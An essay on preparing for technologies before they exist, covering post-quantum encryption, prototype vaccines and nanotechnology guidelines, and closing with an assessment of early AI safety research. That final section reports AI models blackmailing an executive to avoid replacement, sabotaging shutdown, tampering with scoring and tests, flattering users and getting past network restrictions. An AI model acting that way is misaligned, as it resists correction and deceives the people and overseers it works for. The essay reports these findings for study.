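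Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 25 years, upgrading its encryption will take 10 years, and a machine that can break the old encryption is 15 years away. Records sent under the old encryption in year 10 need protection until year 35, but anyone who copied them can read them from year 15, which is 20 years too soon. A shop whose upgrade also takes 10 years, but whose payment codes expire within a day, can wait five years before it starts.

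Late effort cannot protect the copied records, because nobody can re-encrypt a file that a thief already holds. L is zero for these records no matter how much money the hospital has saved, which makes this one of the clearest cases for starting early.

The rule's weakness is that nobody knows Z. Utimaco quotes Mosca as giving, in April 2015, a one-in-seven chance that quantum computers would break some fundamental public-key system by 2026, and an even chance by 2031. By those odds, an organisation in 2015 that needed 11 years to upgrade and five years of secrecy had an even chance of exposure. Nobody had built such a machine by the end of 2026. Mosca had given that outcome a six-in-seven chance, so it is only weak evidence about his estimate for 2031.

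Estimates of when the machine will arrive still vary widely. National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue* reports that Google and others say it could arrive as early as 2029, while many experts expect it in the 2030s. Mondaq's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives a mainstream range of five to twenty years. These estimates may also change. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that a paper of 23 November 2026 described how AI-assisted optimisation could make a quantum attack on RSA more efficient.

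The estimate for Y is better because people have replaced encryption before. NIST says that past transitions took 10 to 20 years from the standard to full use. Counting from the first post-quantum standards in 2024, this one would finish between 2034 and 2044. If the machine arrives in 2035, even the fastest transition leaves exposed some data that must stay secret for more than a year.

Mosca's rule leaves out what the upgrade costs and whether anyone would bother to copy the data, so a bakery with old recipes could conclude from it that it needs to upgrade urgently. Utimaco, like many firms that promote the rule, sells security products to the organisations it advises.

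### A safeguard that failed early

NIST called for replacements in 2016. The competition began with 82 algorithms and had four elimination rounds, according to Mondaq's *nist releases three postquantum cryptography standards*. The first three standards took effect on 14 August 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). One of them, ML-KEM, lets computers agree on a secret key. The others, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, produce digital signatures, which show who sent a message and that nobody has altered it.

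Choosing the algorithms took eight years, and much of that work was hard to speed up. People trust an encryption method because capable mathematicians have spent years trying and failing to break it. More money can pay for more mathematicians, but they still need time to learn the method, have ideas and build on one another's failures. Because these steps had to happen in sequence, it made sense to start early, and Shor had already given the researchers a target to work on.

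Some of the candidates still turned out to be insecure. SIKE relied on the difficulty of finding a path between elliptic curves and had attractively small keys. NIST advanced it to the fourth round in July 2022. Within a month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven had published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. The attack drew on mathematics published in 1997. Earlier in 2022, Ward Beullens had shown how to break a version of the signature scheme Rainbow over a weekend on a laptop.

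SIKE failed even though its designers had not misjudged the quantum computer. Their scheme would have suited any of the possible machines, so f was high, but the computers of 2022 could already break it, so B was zero for anyone who relied on SIKE alone. People who know the function of a future technology know what a safeguard has to withstand, but they can't be sure that the safeguard will work.

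The damage was small because few people relied on SIKE. Google and Cloudflare had tested it on real web traffic in 2019, but they combined it with an established method, so an attacker would have had to break both. If two methods each have a 5% chance of failing and fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. The competition also had other candidates left. Nelson's parallel prototypes had the same advantage, and in both cases the researchers could list the designs they wanted to test.

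### The same replacement for a different threat

The surviving standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. These lattices have extra algebraic structure, which makes the methods more efficient but gives attackers more to exploit. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with an unreleased AI model, that exploits this structure. In July, it had disclosed an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme.

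The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of independent cryptographers, saw the lattice results before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the algorithm is far slower than existing attacks at the sizes people use. It would need far more than 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations. The finding matters because it suggests that increasing those sizes would add much less security than cryptographers had believed. The panel expects someone to improve the attack, and recommends hybrids, more standards with different foundations, and systems that let people replace one algorithm quickly. It also wants the transition away from the old encryption to continue, because a quantum computer could break that encryption with far less effort. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards,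 though it would probably have said so that week in any case.

A few days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. The companies have withheld the details, so outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. But if their account is right, the years spent preparing for quantum computers have had an unplanned benefit, because a replacement already exists for encryption that AI may threaten before quantum computers do.

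This was partly luck, because the new standards might have shared the weakness. A detector for quantum computers would have been useless here, but the researchers had developed a substitute for the vulnerable part, and a substitute is useful whatever goes wrong with the original.

### How far the migration has got

The United States has the most detailed timetable. An executive order of June 2026 requires federal agencies to use quantum-resistant methods for exchanging keys on their most sensitive systems by the end of 2030, and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. NIST will discourage the old public-key methods after 2030 and prohibit them under its standards after 2035, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the order moved the whole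 federal deadline to 2030, but *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) gives 2035 for the remaining systems, which matches NIST's timetable. New purchases for national security systems must comply from 1 January 2027.

Britain wants large organisations moving to post-quantum cryptography to have a plan by 2028, finish their most urgent upgrades by 2031 and complete the rest by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Sets 2035 Deadline for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration*. The European Union's roadmap calls for member states to start by the end of 2026 and critical infrastructure to move by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Preparing For Post-quantum Encryption*. Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft are aiming for 2029, and OpenAI and Anthropic have brought their date forward to the first half of 2027.

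Setting a deadline doesn't guarantee that organisations will migrate. In Infosecurity Magazine's *How Cybersecurity Vendors Are Preparing for the Post-Quantum Era*, the consultant Gregory Carpenter complains that several large organisations are doing more "quantum signalling" than actual work. Replacing the algorithm is often easier than finding every device and program that uses the old one, and some of those devices can't accept an update.

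In 2024 the White House estimated that moving federal systems other than national security systems would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. If the machine has an even chance of arriving in that period and f is close to one, the migration pays for itself if it prevents about $14 billion more in losses than a late start would. That seems likely for a government's secrets, but for the bakery, migrating early could easily cost more than it saves.

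### Vaccines for an unidentified virus

In 2018 the World Health Organization added "Disease X" to its list of priority diseases. It stands for a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to infect people. No laboratory can make a vaccine for it, because a vaccine has to train the immune system to recognise a specific target.

The American vaccine researcher Barney Graham championed the prototype-pathogen method, in which researchers prepare for an unknown virus by studying families of known ones. The viruses known to infect people belong to roughly 25 families, and members of a family often enter cells in similar ways. Researchers choose one or two members of each family and work out the structure of the protein each uses to enter cells. They find the version of the protein that provokes the best antibodies, then test a vaccine in animals and small human trials. When an unknown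 relative appears, they can keep most of the vaccine's design and replace the genetic sequence.

Coronaviruses provided an early and partly accidental test of the method. SARS appeared in 2002 and MERS in 2012, so researchers had two dangerous coronaviruses to study. Graham and his colleagues already knew from a different virus, RSV, that a surface protein can change shape as the virus enters a cell, and that antibodies against the earlier shape work much better. In 2017 they and their collaborators showed that two small substitutions held the MERS spike protein in its earlier shape. The same substitutions also worked on the SARS spike protein.

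On 11 January 2020 scientists released the genome of the new coronavirus. By 13 January Moderna and the US government's researchers had settled on the sequence for their vaccine, including the two substitutions. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, 63 days later. Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine, which used the same substitutions, on 2 December. That was 326 days after the genome's release, whereas vaccines had usually taken several years or more.

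It is harder to say how much of this speed came from the earlier spike research. The Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine worked without the substitutions, and the Chinese company Sinopharm used killed whole virus, a much older technique. CureVac's vaccine included the substitutions but was only about 48% effective in its main trial. Decades of work on messenger RNA, huge government orders and high infection rates during the trials also saved time. However, the Oxford team had already tested its method on MERS, so it too was adapting work on a related virus.

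The method can fail even when researchers know the virus very well. They identified HIV in the early 1980s and still have no vaccine, because it mutates quickly and evades the immune system. A prototype programme would also fail against a new virus with similar traits, and might fail against one from a neglected family. Knowing a virus's family raises f, but by much more for some families than for others.

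### A hundred days, and the money for them

In 2021 the G7 countries backed a "100 Days Mission" to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. A modelling study from Imperial College London later estimated that meeting this target for Covid-19 could have prevented a further 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021.

Moderna's large trial began on 27 July 2020 and gave its first efficacy result on 16 November, 112 days later. Faster laboratory work could not fit that trial into the 100-day target, so regulators would have to accept evidence from immune responses and from earlier trials of a related vaccine. Much of the preparation in this programme therefore consists of human trials that must be finished before the new virus exists. If a funder paid only for structural studies, too little time would remain to use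 them within the 100 days.

CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, sought $3.5 billion for its 2022–2026 plan, and its main fundraising summit raised a little over $1.5 billion. In September 2024 the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases launched a network to study prototype viruses, at about $100 million a year.

American support then weakened. In May 2025 the US health department cancelled awards to Moderna worth about $766 million, mainly for vaccines against pandemic influenza. In August it began winding down 22 messenger-RNA projects worth nearly $500 million, saying that such vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections. Many vaccine researchers disputed this. The department put $500 million into a platform based on killed whole viruses, which it also described as preparation for several threats. In December CEPI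 agreed to contribute up to $54 million towards Moderna's influenza trial. Early in 2026 *Nature* reported that the infectious-disease institute planned to give pandemic preparedness a lower priority. CEPI's funding period ends this year.

The cuts to messenger RNA matter especially for f, because a manufacturer can use much the same equipment whichever virus appears. Suppose that a severe pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any year and costs $10 trillion, that a prototype has a 30% chance of fitting, and that one that fits prevents an additional 5% of the loss compared with starting late. Preparation is then worth 0.02 × 0.3 × $500 billion, or $3 billion a year. If the additional share is only 0.5%, preparation is still worth $300 million a year, three times the planned budget of the American network.

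### Designs for machines nobody could build

Researchers can also try to work out what a technology could do before anyone knows how to make it. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler calls this exploratory engineering. An exploratory engineer designs a system that known physics allows but no one can build with current methods, then calculates how well it would perform.

Early rocket theory shows how this works. In 1903 the Russian teacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed that a rocket gains from burning fuel:

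speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including what is lost to gravity and air resistance. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second, the rocket must start about 23 times as heavy as it finishes. If the exhaust speed turns out a fifth lower than hoped, the ratio rises to about 50. A cautious designer could plan three stages, each of which starts four times as heavy as it finishes, counting everything it carries. Together they give a ratio of 64, so the rocket should still reach orbit with the worse engine.

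The spare capacity is a safety margin. An exploratory engineer can't build and measure a part as an ordinary engineer can, and so has to choose designs that would still work if several estimates were wrong. Exploratory engineering also reaches only modest conclusions. Tsiolkovsky could show that a rocket could reach space without knowing which engine would get it there or whether anyone would pay for it.

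Drexler applied the method to molecular nanotechnology, machines that would build products by placing molecules precisely. In *Nanosystems* (1992) he analysed gears, bearings and computers made of stiff, diamond-like material, partly because stiff parts are easier to calculate. Critics answered that without a path from present tools, a consistent design is no evidence that anyone can build it. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that robotic fingers would be too fat and sticky to place individual atoms. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. In a 2006 review, the US National Research Council found that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of such systems, and it called for experiments.

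An exploratory design can help estimate B, because it indicates how powerful the technology might be. It helps very little with estimating p, because physics allows many machines that nobody will ever want to build.

### The nanotechnology guidelines

In February 1999 the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, held a workshop in Monterey, California, to draft safety guidelines for molecular nanotechnology. The institute published a version in June 2000. The main fear was that tiny machines able to copy themselves might escape and consume the natural world, a scenario known as "grey goo". The guidelines therefore forbade machines that could replicate in an uncontrolled natural environment. They also recommended making replicators depend on an artificial fuel or ingredient, avoiding designs that could evolve, and making machines traceable.

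More than a quarter of a century later, nobody has built the machines. Chemists have made molecular motors, and biologists can fold DNA into chosen shapes, but neither has produced a general-purpose molecular factory. Most commercial "nanotechnology" consists of very small particles in products such as sunscreens and coatings. The main concern has been whether people can safely breathe in or absorb these particles, which rules about replication don't address.

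The proposed form of the technology also changed. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves, because fixed factories could do the work more efficiently. Much of the guidelines concerned a hazard that Drexler himself argued developers did not need to create.

The project's defenders can say that it took only a few dozen people a weekend and some further time to work on a danger that would have been extremely serious if real. The workshop wasn't necessarily a mistake just because the machines didn't arrive. One of its rules would also apply to replicators of a different form, since making a replicator depend on something it can't find outdoors is sensible whether it is made of diamond or protein. Biologists already knew this. In 1976 Roy Curtiss had announced a laboratory strain of bacteria that needed chemicals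 it would rarely find elsewhere.

But the small effort the guidelines took is less of a reason to draft them early than it seems, because they had almost no serial depth. If a weekend was enough to draft them in 1999, a weekend would probably have been enough after somebody had built a prototype, when the drafters would have known what they were regulating. L was close to B, so starting early would have gained little even if the technology had come. The new encryption standards, by contrast, needed years of failed attacks.

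The guidelines may also have hurt the field's reputation. In 2003 Smalley accused Drexler of scaring children with stories of runaway machines, and many researchers with laboratories wanted to keep their distance. Their concern was the field's reputation, whereas Nordmann's was the ethicists' attention. Worry about reputation may have made scientists less willing to discuss more ordinary risks. Nobody has measured that effect, however, and grey goo was already familiar from Drexler's 1986 book and from fiction, so the guidelines can't take much of the blame.

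### What makes early work fit

Someone proposing early work can ask how much the technology could change before the work became useless. New encryption designed to resist quantum computers remains useful if the computer's material, size, owner or arrival date changes. A prototype vaccine remains useful if the virus has a new genetic sequence, but usually not if it belongs to a new family. Most of the nanotechnology guidelines no longer applied once the expected design changed from free-roaming machines to fixed factories.

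Knowing a technology's function helps people prepare only if the function is specific enough to show which safeguards will fail. For example, Shor's algorithm identifies the mathematical problems that encryption must not rely on to resist quantum computers. "A machine that outperforms people at most tasks" also describes a function, but it is too broad for this.

Preparation is also easier when the technology will interact with the rest of the world at a point that people can already study and that won't change much. Web browsers and servers agree on keys at a defined step, so engineers can replace the method used there without redesigning the web. A vaccine acts on the human immune system, which will be much the same whichever virus comes next. People can sometimes create such a point. An organisation that builds its software so that it can replace any algorithm quickly has prepared for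 quantum computers, for new mathematics and for another failure like SIKE's. This may be the best preparation for someone who doesn't know which will come first.

A family of similar cases gives researchers something to experiment on. They could test the two substitutions on MERS because MERS existed. For an unprecedented technology, it is hard to choose the family. People preparing for grey goo compared it to bacteria, which gave them a sensible rule about nutrients but no information about how a diamond-like machine would fail.

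Reusable tools improve the case in another way, because they can earn something even if the technology never arrives. If S is the value of these other uses, early work is worth doing when

p × f × (B − L) + S > c

Research on RSV, for example, helped with the coronavirus vaccines and also led to RSV vaccines that US regulators approved in 2023. A study with a p of 1% might still be a good investment if S covers most of its cost, but its supporters should be able to show who wants those other results.

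### Preparations that nobody remembers

These cases don't show how often early preparation works. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, cites NIST's competition as a particularly good example of planning for things that don't exist yet. It is a good example, but people choose it for that reason, so it may not be typical.

Suppose that 100 groups prepare for different technologies and five of the preparations prove useful. If people remember all five but only one in ten of the others, they will remember about 15 preparations and conclude that a third of them worked, when only one in twenty did. Nobody has a full list of attempts to correct the error with, and groups that gave up had little reason to write about their work.

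How many preparations count as useful also depends on when they are counted. By 2016 Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi in Texas had a SARS vaccine ready for human trials but could not find the money to run them. A count made in 2019 would have listed the vaccine as unused. Hotez and Bottazzi then adapted the work to Covid-19, and India authorised the resulting vaccine in December 2021.

Other preparations turn out not to be needed. When the first astronauts returned from the Moon in July 1969, NASA quarantined them for about three weeks, using a laboratory it had built in Houston for the purpose, in case they had brought back lunar microbes. NASA was preparing for a pathogen no one had identified, and it turned out that there wasn't one. The plan also had a serious flaw, because the recovery team opened the capsule's hatch in the Pacific Ocean, where any microbes inside could have escaped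 before the quarantine began.

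## What became of early work on AI safety

People worked on AI safety for years without knowing what form capable AI would take, so their record offers a rare chance to compare speculative work with the technology that followed. The field was tiny in 2014, when two institutes, one in Berkeley and one in Oxford, did almost all of the work and spent $1.75 million between them, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*. Today's leading systems are large language models, which developers first train to predict the next word and then train further to carry out tasks. OpenAI published the first of its GPT models in 2018, and few safety researchers had planned for such systems before then.

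The early researchers predicted how advanced AI would behave, devised methods for making it safe, and built a field of people and organisations. A prediction can hold for many designs of AI, while a method may depend on a particular one, so f can be high for a prediction and close to zero for a method.

### Predictions about what AI systems would do

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would try to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources, whatever goals they started with. He expected these tendencies unless somebody explicitly counteracted them.

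Suppose a program's only goal is to win chess games. It wins nine games in ten and has 100 left to play, so it will win about 90 more. If its owners switch it off after ten games, it will win only about nine. Preventing the switch-off would therefore gain it about 81 wins, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. The same reasoning applies to a program that makes paper clips or looks for a cure for malaria, because neither can do its job while it is off.

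The argument assumes a system that pursues a goal over time, knows that someone may switch it off, and can act to prevent this. These conditions concern what the system can do, so Omohundro could make the argument without knowing how engineers would build it. The AI researcher Mark Waser disagreed in 2008, replying that highly intelligent systems would tend towards ethical behaviour, and Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* was still dismissing Omohundro's idea in 2018. The phrase about counteracting the drives is a weakness that gets less attention. It makes the claim hard to refute, because if a system lets people switch it off, a defender can always say that its training counteracted the drive.

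By 2025 researchers could test whether AI models would act to avoid being replaced. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement. The models may also have noticed that the situation was contrived. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 55% of the runs where it said it thought the scenario was real, and in under 7% of those where it said it thought it was a test.

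Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave models a series of easy problems and then warned them that the computer was about to shut down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown in up to 97% of runs, even when they were instructed not to interfere. But Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind looked at an earlier version of the experiment and suspected that conflicting orders had confused the models. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the two OpenAI models that had resisted shutdown no longer did so at all. A system that keeps itself running to finish a task fits Omohundro's argument fairly well. But if one clear sentence is enough to stop it, the drive is much weaker than he led people to expect.

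Language models may have learned some of this behaviour from their training text, which includes decades of stories and essays about machines that refuse to be switched off. Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained fairly small models on different mixtures of text about AI. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more, and extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. So Omohundro's prediction may have come true partly because people kept repeating it, which isn't the mechanism he described.

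The warning about badly specified objectives has held up better. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Engineers have since seen examples of the problem. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell asked an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead produced one that used the tracks on a circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. In 2016 OpenAI trained a system to score points in a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, the boat circled, hitting the same few targets and repeatedly catching fire, and scored about 20% more than human players. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) used cases like this to argue that an agent has to understand what its user intends.

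Language models do much the same. In June 2025 METR reported that o3, then OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model, had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of research-engineering tasks, for example by tampering with the program that timed its work. On a larger set of mostly software tasks, it cheated in 8 of 1,087 attempts. METR thought the rates differed mainly because the model could see exactly how it would be scored in the first set. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have had a similar aim, since they were mostly trying to learn how their test was scored.

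This prediction held for evolved circuits, game-playing programs and language models, so its f is close to the maximum. But Bird and Layzell weren't doing safety research, and they noticed the problem because their oscillator was behaving strangely. Experimenters would have found it without any theory. The theorists added the more specific claim that greater intelligence would not fix the problem. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, pointed out that people understand what sex evolved for and use contraception anyway. A machine could likewise understand what its designers meant and still do something else. METR asked o3 ten times whether its cheating was what the user had wanted, and it answered no each time.

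Omohundro's 2008 argument probably did lead people to look for self-preservation in AI systems earlier. Customers rarely tell a chatbot that it is about to be replaced, so somebody had to think of that scenario, and the people who did had been discussing self-preservation for years. But the argument takes an afternoon to understand and needs no equipment, so a researcher who first thought of it in 2023 could still have run the 2025 experiment on time. Like the nanotechnology guidelines, the argument had very little serial depth, and L was close to B.

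The theory also had gaps. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Evans and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Arguments about goal-seeking agents give no reason to expect this, and the researchers found it by accident.

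### The mathematical agenda

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, was one of the two main centers of AI safety research in 2014. Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded it in 2000 under another name, and it shifted to full-time technical research in 2013. Soares and Fallenstein set out its research agenda in 2014.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) accepted that without a working design, most of the work of making a superhuman system safe would be "difficult if not impossible" to begin. So they looked for problems that almost any such system would face, whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred. They compared the state of AI to the early history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because a player's next move doesn't necessarily follow from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude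 Shannon described how a machine could in principle play perfectly by working through the tree of possible moves. No computer could search the whole tree, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts were supposed to approximate. MIRI wanted to describe how general intelligence could work in principle, as Shannon had for chess.

Soares and Fallenstein described the problem of giving a machine a stop button more than ten years before anyone ran shutdown tests on language models. If a machine earns 10 points for finishing its work but only 5 for shutting down after somebody presses the button, it scores highest by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down earns 15 points, it scores highest by pressing the button itself. Making the two rewards equal removes both incentives, but it also leaves the machine with no reason to keep the button working. Soares and Fallenstein called this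 approach a partial solution.

Another problem was logical uncertainty. Someone who hasn't calculated the billionth digit of pi can sensibly give each digit from 0 to 9 a 10% chance, although the answer is already fixed. Standard probability theory can't represent this, because it assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from what it knows. In 2016 MIRI's Scott Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that produces such probabilities and improves them over time, though it is much too slow to use. They treated each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if a statement turns out to be true, and proved that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy could make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited sum.

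MIRI's researchers also helped solve an old problem in game theory, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016*. Players who learn about each other need to start by giving some probability to what their opponents will actually do, which is hard to arrange when the opponents are learning about them in the same way. The solution was a class of strategies broad enough to include the best responses to the strategies in it.

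These results are real mathematics, but it is unclear whether they apply to the AI systems that people built. Although the agenda assumed very little about hardware or software, it assumed that designers would choose how a system reasons and could use a theory of good reasoning to do so. Developers of language models instead choose the training data and procedure. The procedure adjusts billions of numbers, from which the reasoning emerges, and there is no obvious place to install a theory of decision-making.

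Some readers raised a version of this objection at the time. In the discussion under *MIRI's technical research agenda*, one argued that safety and capability have to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype is immensely valuable for thinking about safety. The agenda's author agreed about prototypes but said nobody had one. He doubted that practical work on the systems of 2014 would be relevant later, and listed "deeper neural networks" among the things that would not be enough by themselves. Another critic said that human intelligence is a collection of learned rules of thumb, with no underlying ideal method for a theory to describe. That now looks like a fair description of a language model, but this critic wanted MIRI to work with the developers of CogPrime, a hand-designed architecture that didn't lead to today's systems either.

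Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, reviewed the agenda in 2016. It asked four technical advisors, seven computer science professors and a graduate student to assess MIRI's recent papers, and one of its staff spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research. The advisors compared all of the work to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. This was a judgement about f, conditional on the technology's form, and the condition now looks likely to be met. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year it had considered. But it was not very sure of its verdict, because MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it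 had made progress, and Paul Christiano, the advisor who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years.

MIRI had started to hedge by then. Its *New paper* (2016) announced that about half of its research time would go to a second agenda, on machine learning. Taylor et al. (2016) describe eight topics in it, many of which already interested mainstream researchers. In 2017 MIRI changed direction again and looked for new foundations for AI that would not depend on the usual way of training neural networks. According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), this project had "largely failed". Nate Soares, then its director, could not say whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. MIRI gave up on the project partly because it was going too slowly for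 how soon he thought AGI might arrive.

That admission covers only the work MIRI began in 2017, though people often quote it as a verdict on all of MIRI's research. It is also weak evidence about f, because MIRI never finished this work. The test for early work should include the chance of completing it. If a theoretical programme has a 20% chance of success and a 25% chance of fitting the eventual technology, only one such programme in twenty will be useful once that technology arrives.

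In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, explained in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the field had made little progress compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI". By December 2025 MIRI described itself as having a communications team and a governance team. One employee, giving a personal view under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, still called the original mathematical research "a slam dunk at the time" because its ideas had become basic to later discussions of agency. Influencing those discussions is a much smaller achievement than producing a safeguard. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a history of the field's research directions, finds that this line of work has shrunk but not quite ended, and that the field absorbs old directions more often than it drops them.

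### Methods tied to machine learning

The four advisors who reviewed MIRI's papers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei. In June 2016 they and two colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It took a very different approach from MIRI's, describing five problems that researchers could study in existing machine-learning systems. Its main example was a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to (side effects), or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees one (reward hacking). Its owners can't check everything it does (scalable oversight). It might put a wet mop in a socket while learning to mop (safe exploration), and habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

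The problems on the list are still important. Reward hacking and scalable oversight are now large research areas, and safe exploration became an urgent problem for OpenAI in September 2026, when an agent in training got past its network restrictions. Most of the paper's suggested remedies have held up less well, because many suited small agents learning in simple simulated worlds.

A year later Christiano, Amodei and four colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train systems to do things that people can recognise but can't easily specify, such as a backflip. A person watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that would explain the choices:

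chance of preferring clip A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the reward model predicts that people will pick A about 73% of the time. When people choose differently, training adjusts the scores. The robot then practises using scores from the reward model, which can judge far more attempts than a person could. It learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

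The paper appeared in the same month as the Google paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so the method could not have been developed with such models in mind. It still worked on them because it needs only a pair of outputs and a person to say which is better. OpenAI was applying it to language models in 2019, and in 2022 used it to train them to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of one of these models to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. ChatGPT followed later that year. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, an announcement from a safety research institute, calls the method transformative for the field.

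By 2026 developers had extended the original method by having AI systems do much of the comparing, and training for mathematics and programming relied heavily on answers that a computer could check. The method's inventors noticed a flaw in it at the start. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it had grasped it. Models that learn from human approval still do something similar when they flatter their users, which is why OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The method also becomes less reliable as systems produce work that people can't judge. This is the scalable oversight problem, described the year before the method was introduced.

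Work on existing neural networks was only partly speculative, since researchers could experiment on them but were betting that later systems would be similar. They were right. Soares bet that later systems would be different, and he could not have known he would be wrong. It is therefore too simple to say that practical research succeeded where theory failed. The two kinds of research also overlapped somewhat. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which planned to extend learning from preferences to harder tasks, says it builds on problem definitions from both MIRI's agenda and *Concrete Problems*.

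### People, money and speed

The best evidence for field-building is the careers of the same four advisors, because Open Philanthropy chose them in 2016, before anyone knew what they would go on to do. Amodei and Olah co-founded Anthropic. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center and later led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley and co-founded an institute that studies how AI models work. METR, which measured the time horizons and investigated the Hugging Face attack, began as a project at Christiano's centre.

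MIRI trained people too. Buck Shlegeris and Evan Hubinger both worked there in 2020. Shlegeris went on to run Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted. Hubinger went on to lead a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in the company's safety methods. Neither needed MIRI's mathematics for this work, but their understanding of the problem still applied after the technology changed form.

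This is still a list of successes, and few people keep track of researchers who left. A fairer sample would be everyone who won a grant in 2015, when the Future of Life Institute held the first large funding round. The institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) says it gave $7.1 million to 37 teams, four times what the whole field had spent in 2014. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* adds that nearly 300 teams applied, and that three winning projects were about learning what people want by watching them. Owain Evans led one of these at Oxford, and ten years later his group discovered emergent misalignment. Following up all 37 teams and comparing them with the rejected applicants would be much more informative than any list of famous names.

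Spending on AI safety grew quickly. AI Impacts puts it at $3.3 million in 2015 and perhaps $6.6 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had safety programmes. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives about $9 million for 2017, five times the 2014 level. FAR.AI alone has since raised over $30 million to double its staff of 15 researchers. There is no good recent headcount for the field, though EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* gives an unverified estimate of about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, up from 400 in 2022.

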